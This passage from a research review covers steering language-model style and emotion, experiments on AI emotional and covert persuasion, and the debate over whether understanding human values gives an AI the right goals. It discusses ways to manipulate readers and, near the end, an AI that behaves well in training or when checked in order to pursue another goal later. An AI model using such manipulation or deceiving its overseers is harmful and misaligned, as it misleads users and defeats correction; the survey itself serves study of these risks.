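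The steering results give better evidence that the remainders matter. Tran and colleagues used a program to score how closely the output matched the author's style. Steering with the shared part alone scored 0.267, adding the remainders raised this to 0.339, and reversing them lowered it to 0.153. Steering with the remainders alone scored below zero. An author's style therefore doesn't behave like a sum of independent attributes.

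A merging method that gives more weight to large, mutually consistent components scored 0.485, compared with 0.442 for a plain average. But the direction for figurative language alone scored 0.463, so combining four aspects added little to the best single one.

A clear advantage of steering over written requests was that it copied less of the sample text. When Tran and colleagues showed Llama 3.2 3B a sample and asked it to rewrite a Reddit post in that style, the output was on average 23 times as long as the post and repeated much of the sample's wording. Its overlap with the sample was 0.59, where 1 means complete overlap, compared with 0.04 for the steered output. A request that described the aspects of style in words reduced the overlap to 0.11, but its output matched the author's style less well than the steered output, scoring 0.558 versus 0.676 on a measure calculated by software.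 People compared the steered text only with text from a specially trained system, and preferred the steered text in 61.6 per cent of the comparisons where they had a preference.

### Positive and negative news in different tones

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can change tone without changing sentiment. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In one event, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation. The casual negative version begins "We got a confusing message about the time change", while in the formal one the notice was "inadequately communicated".

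They subtracted the activations for each negative text from those for its positive counterpart. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average differences for the various sets of tones or audiences pointed in almost exactly the same direction (a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1). But this shared sentiment direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical individual difference. The averages were more alike than the individual differences because averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one pair of texts.

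After Du and colleagues removed the shared direction, some of what remained was systematic. They could still use it to identify the tone or audience more often than with shuffled labels. The models therefore represent the contrast between good and bad news somewhat differently in formal and casual text. Much of the rest may just come from the wording of each pair.

They then asked Llama in the prompt for one tone, such as formal, while steering it towards the opposite tone along a direction from which they had removed any sentiment component. GPT-4o compared the steered texts with controls, including texts produced with no steering and with random directions, and judged the steered text closer to the steered tone in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8 per cent). The outcome stayed positive or negative, as requested, in 150 of 152 texts.

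This is good evidence that tone is separable from whether the sentiment is positive or negative, at least in one-sentence texts. It doesn't show that the strength of the sentiment stayed the same, because the judge checked only whether the outcome was still good or bad. An enthusiastic version of good news may well sound more positive than a restrained one. The formal–casual direction also applied to sentences that GPT-4o had not written, correctly ordering 18 of 20 pairs by a human writer, compared with about 10 for random directions.

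### Strange prose, by request and by steering

Written requests and steering can also produce different kinds of text. In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B write prose with the unexplained wrongness of films by Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. They built one direction from 60 pairs of plain and strange literary passages. They built a second kind of direction from pairs that were equally literary but differed in whether something impossible happened.

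The first direction made stories more literary but hardly any stranger at moderate strength. At high strength, it made them strange but much less coherent. Adding a direction of the second kind in the next layer produced strange prose that was easier to follow. In one story, a woman stands on a cliff "staring at the cliff", and then "They said the cliff was not there."

When Vechtomova and colleagues prompted the model for fragmented or experimental prose, it relied on familiar devices such as ellipses, missing capitals and broken sentences. One story began "foggy light... orange and grey, the world around me... blur". The steered sentences were usually complete but contradicted themselves, as in "The bus that was coming, was not."

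Six readers rated stories without knowing how Vechtomova and colleagues had produced them. They gave the steered stories 3.75 out of 5 for strangeness and the prompted ones 3.46. They also judged the steered story stranger in 16 of 24 direct comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. The difference was clearer in their comments, which described strange events in the steered stories and strange formatting in the prompted ones.

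A written request might still produce the same effect. The prompts in this comparison asked for broken language, and the model supplied it. A fairer prompt would have asked for complete, matter-of-fact sentences that contradict one another.

The steered stories also included features that none of the passages used to find the directions had, such as a shift from "a single figure" to "I" partway through a scene. This is hard to explain if the directions only promoted words from those passages. But some of these features may be damage that happens to read well, because slightly stronger steering produced "The sound of the sound of the sound".

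Users can only request changes they think of. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave 16 people sliders that steered Qwen3.5-4B along the main directions in which its own replies to a prompt varied. Another model gave the sliders names such as "Formality" and "Vividness". All 16 wanted to adjust these qualities, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them in a written prompt. One liked a slider called "Dissonance" for a storm scene and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it".

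The sliders took less effort than written requests, and people felt equally successful with both. But Mallavarapu and Gu also asked whether each slider changed only what its label described. The median answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which was not reliably above neutral. People were evenly split on which method they would use for their own writing. Those who preferred written requests valued being able to say exactly what they wanted.

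### Which attributes are separable?

Formality is the best candidate for a separable attribute. Several models have an effective direction for it, and steering can change it without turning good news into bad. But formality also rose when Chang and colleagues asked for harder texts. An attribute can therefore be separable from some attributes and not others, and formality seems largely separable from whether news is good or bad, but not from reading difficulty.

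The rewrites that Tran and colleagues used to build their directions show which aspects a model can change on written request without changing the others. Tran and colleagues told the model to change one aspect and keep the meaning. They then had GPT-4.1 judge how much each of six aspects had changed in 200 rewrites per request.

| Aspect the model was told to change | Rewrites in which that aspect changed most |
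|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% |
| Tone | 93.5% |
| Syntax | 87.0% |
| Perspective | 63.5% |
| Figurative language | 50.5% |
| Structure | 25.5% |

By this measure, vocabulary and tone seem separable, while structure, figurative language and perspective seem bundled with other aspects. But reorganising a paragraph usually requires new sentences, which also changes the syntax, even when a human editor does it. The low figure for structure may therefore reflect how texts work more than how the model represents them. The evidence for bundling inside models is stronger for emotion, because steering towards pleasant text also raised arousal even though the model could change arousal alone.

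Rhyme, screenplay format, instructions that include a number, and very specific characters seem to lack a simple direction. Xu and Sheng couldn't use a single direction to produce a convincing "botanist specializing in subtropical orchids", although written prompts gave better results. The models can still produce many of these styles. For example, Subbiah and colleagues calculated their rhyme direction from rhyming text that the same models had written on request. To rhyme, a model has to keep track of where each line ends and which sound to repeat, and adding the same vector at every token can't supply that information.

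## What emotional reframing does to readers' judgement

A useful definition of manipulation is influence that works by weakening or bypassing a person's reasoning. Persuasion is broader, since it includes changing someone's mind by giving them good reasons. Emotional writing can be honest. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fear, which is justified when the house is burning.

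The alarming version of the library sentence, "By the weekend this town will have no library", is a fair warning if the town has only one library. If it has a second, the sentence is false, and the alarm it causes might stop readers from checking. We therefore can't judge whether a text is manipulative by its emotional intensity. Researchers have to test whether readers reason less well about the emotional version and whether their beliefs or actions change as a result. Most experiments measure only one of these.

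### Emotional versions of bad arguments

Chen and colleagues used fallacies, arguments whose reasons don't support their conclusions, to measure both reasoning and belief. They took short examples of five common types from educational websites: generalising from too few cases, attacking a person instead of a claim, treating popularity as proof, mistaking a coincidence for a cause, and assuming the conclusion. One example argued that because more and more people keep ferrets, ferrets must make wonderful companions.

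Eight models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, rewrote the arguments to evoke anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise. Two of their four strategies added a sentence, either an anecdote or a mental picture. The other two changed only the wording, using vivid description or "loaded" words with strong associations. The mental picture for the ferret argument described "their little bodies twisting and turning with pure delight".

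Human judges first checked 200 of the rewrites, 25 from each model. Chen and colleagues report that emotional appeal rose in 94 per cent of them and that the fallacy remained in 89 per cent, but that judges identified a different emotion from the intended one in 74 per cent.

The 94 per cent figure seems to describe averages and not individual texts, since it matches the 30 out of 32 combinations of model and strategy whose average emotional appeal was higher than that of the originals. The increase was also modest. A second group of judges gave the rewrites 2.41 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.08 for the originals. The 74 per cent mismatch doesn't fit the match rates listed for the eight models, which average 36 per cent and would put the mismatch nearer 64 per cent. Random guessing among six emotions and "none" would match about 14 per cent of the time, so the models had some control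 over which emotion they conveyed, but not much.

The judges usually agreed on whether the fallacy had survived, differing on only two of the 20 arguments they both checked. They agreed much less about emotion. Their ratings of emotional appeal had a correlation of 0.20, and their agreement on which emotion a text was meant to evoke was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the mismatch between the intended emotion and the one the judges identified may therefore come from the judges' disagreement with each other.

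For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the four models that best preserved the reasoning without losing much coherence. They dropped vivid language, which had damaged the fallacy in about a quarter of cases. Three people read each of 200 original arguments and 800 emotional versions. These readers chose the emotion they felt most strongly, named the type of fallacy or answered "none", and rated how convincing the argument was.

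The researchers scored the readers' answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. For circular arguments, precision is the share of arguments readers labelled circular that are circular, and recall is the share of circular arguments that readers labelled circular.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If readers label 40 arguments as circular and are right about 30, precision is 0.75. If 60 arguments are actually circular, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6. The table gives the average F1 across the possible answers. Convincingness is measured in standard deviations from each reader's own average. The second and third columns cover all eight models, and the last two cover the four in the main experiment.

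| Version | Fallacy survived | Judges identified the intended emotion | Readers' F1 | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Mental picture | 99% | 23% | 0.505 | 0.012 |
| Anecdote | 94% | 32% | 0.468 | 0.096 |
| Loaded words | 87% | 53% | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Vivid language | 74% | 35% | not tested | not tested |

The average F1 fell from 0.563 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. The share of arguments that readers recognised as fallacious in any way fell less, from about 91 to 86 per cent. Convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations.

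### Did the emotion weaken readers' reasoning?

Loaded words made fallacies harder to identify, but they also made the arguments slightly less convincing. If readers accepted the conclusion because they had missed the flaw, we would expect loaded words to make the arguments more convincing.

Anecdotes made the arguments somewhat more convincing, but an anecdote can add evidence as well as emotion. In an argument for the paranormal, the added story claimed that the writer and some friends had "captured some compelling evidence" in a haunted hotel. This new claim might itself persuade a reader, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of emotional framing, which leaves the facts unchanged. Loaded words can also change a claim. For example, a model changed people who "don't like" K-pop to people who "hate" it.

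The drop in F1 has other possible explanations. All the arguments were fallacious, so readers who became more generous and answered "none" more often would score worse, even if they could still tell good arguments from bad ones. Readers who noticed that something was wrong but confused one fallacy with another would also score worse. The experiment also compared the emotional versions with human-written originals, not with neutral rewrites by the same models, so AI rewriting itself may have made the fallacies harder to identify. Extra length doesn't seem to be the cause, since readers tended to do better on the versions with more added words.

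The small change in convincingness may also understate the effect of emotion. Readers gave 59 per cent of the arguments the lowest possible rating, and the average rating was 1.67 out of 5. A real propagandist would probably start with better arguments than these textbook examples.

Readers reported feeling an emotion for only about half of the arguments. When they felt fear, their F1 was 0.283, compared with 0.437 when they felt nothing and 0.528 when they felt enjoyment. They also found arguments that evoked fear, sadness or enjoyment more convincing than average, and those that evoked anger or disgust less convincing. Chen and colleagues suggest that fear and sadness impair reasoning, and that enjoyment makes people more open to an argument without stopping them from seeing its flaws. But the researchers could not assign feelings at random, so some readers may have felt afraid because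 they had accepted a bad argument about a danger.

### Raising and lowering the emotion in better arguments

Two of the same researchers had already tested more realistic arguments in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025). They used 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, taken from parliamentary debates, an online portal and an existing research collection. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of an issue, but one was more emotional.

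GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the other. Readers then compared the arguments in four combinations: the original pair, two pairs with one argument rewritten, and a pair with both rewritten. They never compared an argument with its rewrite, because their opinions about whether emotion belongs in an argument might have influenced their answers.

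Chen and Eger compare which of two arguments a reader prefers before and after GPT-4o makes the emotional one calmer. They count emotion as having helped if the reader first prefers the emotional argument and then stops, and as having hurt if the reader first prefers the other argument and then stops.

Readers' preferences stayed the same in 54 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of eight percentage points. On the online portal, it helped and hurt about equally often. In the German research collection, which covered health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30 per cent of cases and helped in 14 per cent. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics often call for factual evidence.

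An argument can lose some force and still be the better of two, so an unchanged preference doesn't mean that emotion had no effect. Readers may also change their minds at random, which counts as emotion helping if they first preferred the emotional argument and as emotion hurting if they first preferred the other one. So the differences between sources may partly reflect which of the original arguments were better. Still, the results give little support to the idea that adding emotion reliably makes an argument more convincing.

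### What models write when asked to persuade

Asking a model for emotional persuasion changes more than the tone of its text. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral to argue about subjects such as abortion and climate change, using either emotional or rational arguments. All the models were released in 2024 or earlier.

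Four researchers checked 517 of the responses for common persuasion techniques. When asked for emotional arguments, the models more often appealed to the reader's past commitments, to liking and sympathy, to what other people do, and to scarcity. When asked for rational arguments, they appealed more to authority. The emotional and rational arguments therefore differed in their reasons as well as their wording, which makes it hard to separate the effect of emotional wording from the effect of the argument.

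A word-counting program found more emotional words in the emotional responses, as expected, but also more words associated with thinking, such as words for insight and certainty. Angry words were more common in the rational responses. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues take the additional thinking words to mean that emotional requests can produce complex rational arguments. But word counts don't measure the quality of reasoning, and nobody tested how the responses affected readers.

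Without instructions about emotion, models seem to rely mainly on arguments and information. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and had one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the persuasive techniques. Appeals to logic appeared in 69 per cent of ordinary replies and 77 per cent of replies from models told to be as persuasive as possible. Popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit appealed to logic only 23 per cent of the time, and to negative emotions more often than the models did. The labels describe the form of a reply, so a bad argument could still count as an appeal to logic.

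### Emotion compared with information

The largest persuasion experiments suggest that information changes opinions more effectively than emotional reframing does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27 per cent more so. These methods worked by helping the models find and use information quickly, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

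Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

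The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut the average number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points, but their sense of being understood fell by only about 7.

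The human persuaders said they had relied more on emotional or personal approaches (stories, the other person's values or careful listening) than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. These conversations were not clearly more persuasive than the others. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and the researchers had told the AI to use information, so the experiment did not compare emotional AI with informative AI.

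The same study also shows why information is not always a safer way to influence people than emotion. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. Persuading people with 37 claims they can't check in a few minutes fits the definition of manipulation as well as telling them a frightening story does. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the AI's long, fast messages had left people less time to think critically. If so, its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, but they did not. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

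Information is less effective at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. They compared eight strategies, including evoking emotion, helping people plan when and how to act, and giving them information about the issue.

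Information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Planning, the best single strategy, raised it by 21.2 points, and a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Emotional appeals were not especially effective at getting people to sign. They ranked above information but below the top three strategies, so their effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points.

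The strategies may have worked on different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who did. An emotional appeal could therefore help get sympathetic people to act, even if it rarely changes an opponent's mind.

Facts can also affect people emotionally. In a fundraising experiment reported with the debating results, an AI instructed to explain what donations achieve raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. Participants also rated the AI higher for stirring their emotions, though this may partly reflect a good overall impression, since they rated it higher on every other quality too. Still, the result suggests that experiments comparing "emotion" with "information" are not comparing two separate things.

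### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Participants in these experiments agreed to talk to a persuader. In ordinary use, a company could instead have its chatbot slip slanted remarks into answers on other subjects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 Americans who used a specially built chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

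Over eight weeks, the covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about one proposal, these changes were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, but among those who did encounter the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared to 212 in the open one. And people answered the survey immediately after the open conversation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hiding an attempt to persuade makes it weaker.

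Velez and colleagues did not vary the emotional tone, so their results are not direct evidence about emotional framing. But they suggest that an effect measured when people read a text in an experiment may shrink greatly when people come across the text in passing. The covert approach also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator, because people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

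### Precise control or rough framing?

The models in these studies would be unreliable tools for manipulating readers through precise control of their emotions. They often conveyed a different emotion from the one requested, and language models also tend to write less intense emotion than people ask for. Readers found arguments less convincing when they felt anger or disgust, so an appeal intended to frighten people could backfire if it disgusted them instead.

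Rough emotional framing needs much less skill. Readers in the fallacy experiment became worse at identifying flaws even though the models often missed the intended emotion. GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 32 to 70 billion parameters wrote those texts, so this doesn't require the most advanced systems. A manipulator could also generate hundreds of versions, show them to small groups and keep whichever got the most clicks or donations, without the model or the manipulator knowing why it succeeded. None of these experiments tested this method.

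I therefore think rough emotional framing, which is easy to produce, is a more plausible danger than precise emotional control, but the evidence that it changes beliefs is weak. On average, it had close to no effect on how convincing fallacies were, and its effect on better arguments depended on the subject. The evidence is much stronger for the danger of a chatbot that makes many confident claims, some of them false. Emotion may add to this danger by moving people who already agree with a claim to act on it. It may also do harm when nobody intends to manipulate, as when a model trained to sound warm agrees with a user's mistake.

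Newer models may control emotion more accurately than the eight that Chen and colleagues tested. Better control would matter most if particular emotions impair reasoning, which the fallacy experiment could not establish. To test this, researchers could use texts that reliably evoke fear or sadness, include sound arguments as well as fallacies, and compare each text with a neutral rewrite by the same model.

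### Can neutral rewriting protect readers?

The same ability could help readers if a browser or news app offered calmer versions of emotional texts. Models seem able to produce them. In Chen and Eger's experiment, readers found GPT-4o's calmer versions less emotional than the originals in every collection of arguments. Raters also scored how well 50 rewrites, half calmer and half more emotional, preserved the original content. The average was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in detail.

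But Chen and Eger did not test whether the calmer versions helped people notice bad reasoning, and a related experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

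The style of the explanation did not significantly affect how often people were right. People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none. Extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated language, had a weaker effect. A further analysis suggested that explanations made people follow wrong predictions at least as much as right ones. A calm tone may therefore make a mistaken claim seem more trustworthy, and obvious exaggeration may make readers wary.

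Marusich and colleagues studied explanations of predictions rather than emotional arguments, so their study is only indirect evidence about neutral rewriting. A direct test would give readers emotional arguments, some sound and some fallacious, with or without a calmer version alongside. If the calmer version helped, readers who saw it would reject more of the fallacies without rejecting more of the sound arguments.

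A rewriting tool that passed this test could still remove something readers need. When Llama polished hostile messages, it made them more polite but hid how hostile the writers were. A calm rewrite of a warning about a burning house could also keep every fact and still leave readers less aware of the danger. Showing the original beside the neutral version would let readers see what the emotion added and decide whether it was justified.

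## What such requests can show about understanding human values

A notice about a closing library saddens readers partly because they value the library. If a model can make that notice sadder on request, it may know something about what those readers value. The argument runs as follows:

1. To make a text more moving or beautiful, a model has to predict how people will respond to it.
2. Those responses partly express what people value.
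3. A model that succeeds therefore represents some human values.

A model can't look up the best rewrite of a new paragraph, whereas it might pass an ethics questionnaire by repeating common opinions. This makes the argument attractive, though each step is open to objections.

### Can a model succeed without predicting readers' responses?

A model may please readers by imitating writers who understood them, without itself knowing what readers like. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's complete works greatly improved experts' opinion of its writing, although the training data included no readers' ratings.

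A model may also rely on surface cues, such as sad words or the tendency of stories to become more intense towards the end. *LitArc-Bench* tests for both. In June 2026, 81 adults at a university in Beijing each read between one and ten of 39 literary excerpts in Chinese. Each excerpt was divided into seven parts, and after each part the readers rated valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of being in control) from 1 to 9. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the same parts without seeing what came next.

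Agreement with readers was weak evidence of understanding, because it could be produced without using the text at all. The average pattern from the other 38 excerpts correlated at 0.47 with readers' average arousal ratings. A typical reader's arousal ratings, which are noisier than an average, correlated at only 0.27 with the average of the other readers.

The researchers therefore predicted the human ratings from position in the excerpt and a list of emotional words, then subtracted these predictions from the actual ratings. For dominance, they could remove only the effect of position. They compared each model's ratings with the remaining human ratings for the right excerpt and for the 38 wrong ones. All three models matched the right excerpt better on all three scales. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the models' ratings with one fixed pattern for every excerpt.

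The models also did better than chance when readers' responses moved against the usual pattern. Guessing would predict the direction of these changes correctly 50 per cent of the time. For the larger changes, the models were correct 69 to 76 per cent of the time for valence, and 53 to 68 per cent for arousal and dominance.

These results make it unlikely that the models relied only on position and single words. They might still have relied on a stock of familiar situations, such as deathbeds and reunions. That objection weakens as the stock grows, because knowing which situations sadden people is part of the understanding in question.

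The experiment tested prediction rather than rewriting, so a model could do well on it and still write a flat paragraph. The models also predicted how readers' responses rose and fell better than the exact level of those responses, so they may be able to identify the saddest part of a story without accurately predicting how sad readers will find it.

### Whose responses, and who judges them?

A model that predicts readers' responses well may still have learned only the most common taste. In the experiment with 50 authors, general readers slightly preferred the prompted models' writing, while experts usually preferred the human imitations.

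In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) investigated why studies of AI fiction reach conflicting conclusions. They combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 people, including critics, students and lay readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in sentiment. They then trained a classifier for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader preferred, and recorded which features it used most.

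The readers fell into two broad groups. Preferences in one group, mainly non-experts, depended more on readability and richness of language, while those in the other, mainly experts, depended more on how themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how sentiment changed.

Some of this difference may arise because critics and lay readers mostly rated different stories on different questionnaires. The method also measures how useful a feature was for predicting someone's choices, but not whether that person wanted more or less of it. Still, the study gives a reason to test predictions for specific groups, since an average can hide opposite responses.

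Only readers can settle whether a rewrite moved them. Using the model to judge its own rewrites would make the test circular. If the model wrongly associates beauty with elaborate description, it will add elaborate description and then give the result a high score. A second model may share the mistake, especially if its developers trained it on similar text and preferences. The model judge that gave every AI story full marks on six qualities shows how badly model judging can fail.

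### Being moved is not the same as valuing

Even if a model predicts readers' responses, it might still have little information about their values, because people don't always approve of what moves them. Someone can cry at a film and think it was manipulative, or enjoy a frightening story about something they would hate to happen.

Readers' emotional responses to a text depend on their values. A story about a missing child frightens people because they care about children. But the strength of a response also depends on suspense, mood and personal memories, so we can't infer how important a value is from how strongly readers respond. Two versions of a charity appeal may also move readers equally, but readers may approve of one and resent the other for hiding relevant facts.

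Judgements of beauty are closer to values, since calling a text beautiful is a way of valuing it. However, they concern how a text should be written, and two people who agree about that may disagree about religion, justice or family life. To connect style with values of this kind, researchers have to measure both.

### When style and values conflict

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can take account of a user's values and preferred style at the same time. They took 18 value profiles from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and authority. They combined each profile with all 16 possible sets of preferences on four aspects of style (long or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold), which gave 288 imaginary users.

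GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 24 questions. The answers leaned towards opposite sides of an issue, such as whether family is important, without quoting the survey. GPT-4o then rewrote them in different styles. Ghate and colleagues used these to build two main kinds of pair:

- The answers express different values, and their styles may match or differ.
- The answers take the same side, and only the style differs.

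Four aspects of style, with six pairs for each, gave 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons. Six models had to choose the answer that the user would prefer. Four were general language models, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two were reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences and often use to train chatbots.

The best model was right 42 per cent of the time when it had no information about the user, and about 75 per cent when it had the full profile. A full profile contained around 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 per cent.

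That last figure is partly a result of how the test was made, because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given just the relevant information. The figure therefore shows that the remaining questions have recognisable answers, not that models nearly always understand how values apply. The 25-point gap is more informative because it shows that models often failed to pick out what mattered from a long description of a person, which they would need to do for a real user.

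Writing out its reasoning first improved GPT-4.1-Mini's score by five or six points when it had information about the user's values, but helped less with style. In one example, the user said that God was not important in their life but held traditional views about children. Without reasoning, the model chose a religious answer. With reasoning, it distinguished between the two views and chose an answer that recognised secular alternatives. Applying values seems to have needed more reasoning than matching a tone.

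Ghate and colleagues then had the models choose between an answer that agreed with the user's values but had the wrong style and one that had the right style but fitted those values less well. The user's profile didn't indicate which mattered more. On average, the models chose the answer with the better style about 66 per cent of the time and the one with the better values about 34 per cent, a gap of 32.83 percentage points. For one of the reward models, the gap was 46.6 points.

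The models might have missed the relevant value in the long list, so the researchers repeated the test with four statements about values and four about style. The models still favoured style.

Choosing style over values isn't always a mistake. Someone who asks for short answers may prefer a short one that they partly disagree with. Sometimes the answer that fitted the user's values less well was only more neutral, as with some answers about abortion. The users were also imaginary, so no one could ask them which answer they wanted.

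Even with these limits, the result weakens the inference from style to values. A model can recognise that someone wants a warm answer but miss which values they want it to support. Accuracy was about three points lower when the style in question was warmth. Ghate and colleagues suggest that a warm or cold tone makes it harder for models to judge the values in an answer.

Even without a profile, the models tended to favour secular values, and most of them chose longer, colder and more difficult answers, although Gemini chose concise ones. A chatbot trained on such choices may learn the models' preferences instead of the user's.

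### Did GPT-4 make human values easier to specify?

The argument from style is a small part of the debate about what a model's understanding of people shows. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device that makes a specified outcome more likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother may fall from a window. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes a person's entire morality.

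In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made part of this problem easier than some people had expected. He mainly meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

Barnett distinguished between an AI that understands human values but might lie about what it knows or stay silent, and one that makes this understanding available to us. The second kind would give us a function we could use to rate how good a described outcome is. In Barnett's view, MIRI had treated such a function as hard to build, and GPT-4 was close to providing one. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. It also tended to do what they meant instead of taking their words literally.

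Requests about style illustrate Barnett's point. "Make this more moving" leaves almost everything unspecified, and a system that took it literally could put "sad" in every sentence. A model that instead chooses a fitting detail or changes the rhythm has inferred much of what the user meant. The user can see the result and correct it, and so can make use of the model's knowledge.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to have trouble predicting what humans approve of. In a preface added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, he wrote that the essay is about the complexity of what we would need an AI to want. An AI could know all the many details of our values while pursuing something else. He compared progress in prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because the parts might be useful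 but don't remove the main obstacle.

Bensinger explained why it might be harder to give an AI the right goals than accurate beliefs. False beliefs cause an AI to make mistakes in many tasks, so training it to be more capable tends to correct them. A wrong goal need not cause such mistakes. An AI could even behave well throughout training because it had worked out that good behaviour would help it achieve a different goal later.

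One objection is that developers can also penalise bad behaviour, so training can correct goals as well as beliefs. This is reasonable for behaviour that people can recognise as bad, but it is less convincing if an AI with the wrong goal behaves just like one with the right goal whenever developers check.

Soares questioned whether ordinary moral judgement was accurate enough. He thought the hard part was identifying what would remain good when a very powerful system pursued it as far as possible. A function for scoring outcomes may work in everyday cases and still give its highest score to something terrible. Writing could present the same problem on a small scale, since a model trained to maximise predicted ratings for beauty might find text that exploits errors in the predictions instead of text that readers love.

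### Understanding, caring and reflection

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or had solved the problem of controlling advanced AI, so the two sides agree that understanding is not enough. They disagree about how much of the problem a usable description of human values would solve, and about whether MIRI ever considered this a major part of the problem. Bensinger said MIRI had not, though he accepted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language models to become so good at language so early.

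Success at emotional writing is evidence that a model understands what people value, but not that it will act to protect it. A fraudster who writes a moving appeal may understand exactly what the victim loves. Steering Claude with internal emotion directions changed which activities it preferred, which is some evidence of a link between emotion and choice. But a preference between listed activities does not show that a model would reliably protect what people care about when doing so conflicts with another goal.

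"Human values" also has two senses in this debate. It can mean what people say and choose now, or what they would value if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. We can learn much less about the second from GPT-4's answers to everyday moral questions, because people haven't finished that thinking themselves.

Barnett replied that an AI with a limited task would not need such a complete account. To rescue someone from a fire, it would need roughly the judgement of an ordinary person. He also pointed out that the example in Yudkowsky's essay depends on judgements that people already make, such as preferring a mother to be alive and unhurt.

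Barnett's evidence should therefore reassure us a good deal about an assistant that does limited tasks while people check its work, but much less about a powerful AI that acts where nobody can correct it, since such an AI would need the right goals as well as the right knowledge. Literary ratings come from the first, easier setting, where a person reads a finished text and judges it.

### A better test

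A stronger test would ask a model to predict how particular groups will respond to small changes in a text. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. Choose new texts and define the groups of readers in advance.
2. Produce two versions of each text with the same facts, one intended to be more moving and the other less.
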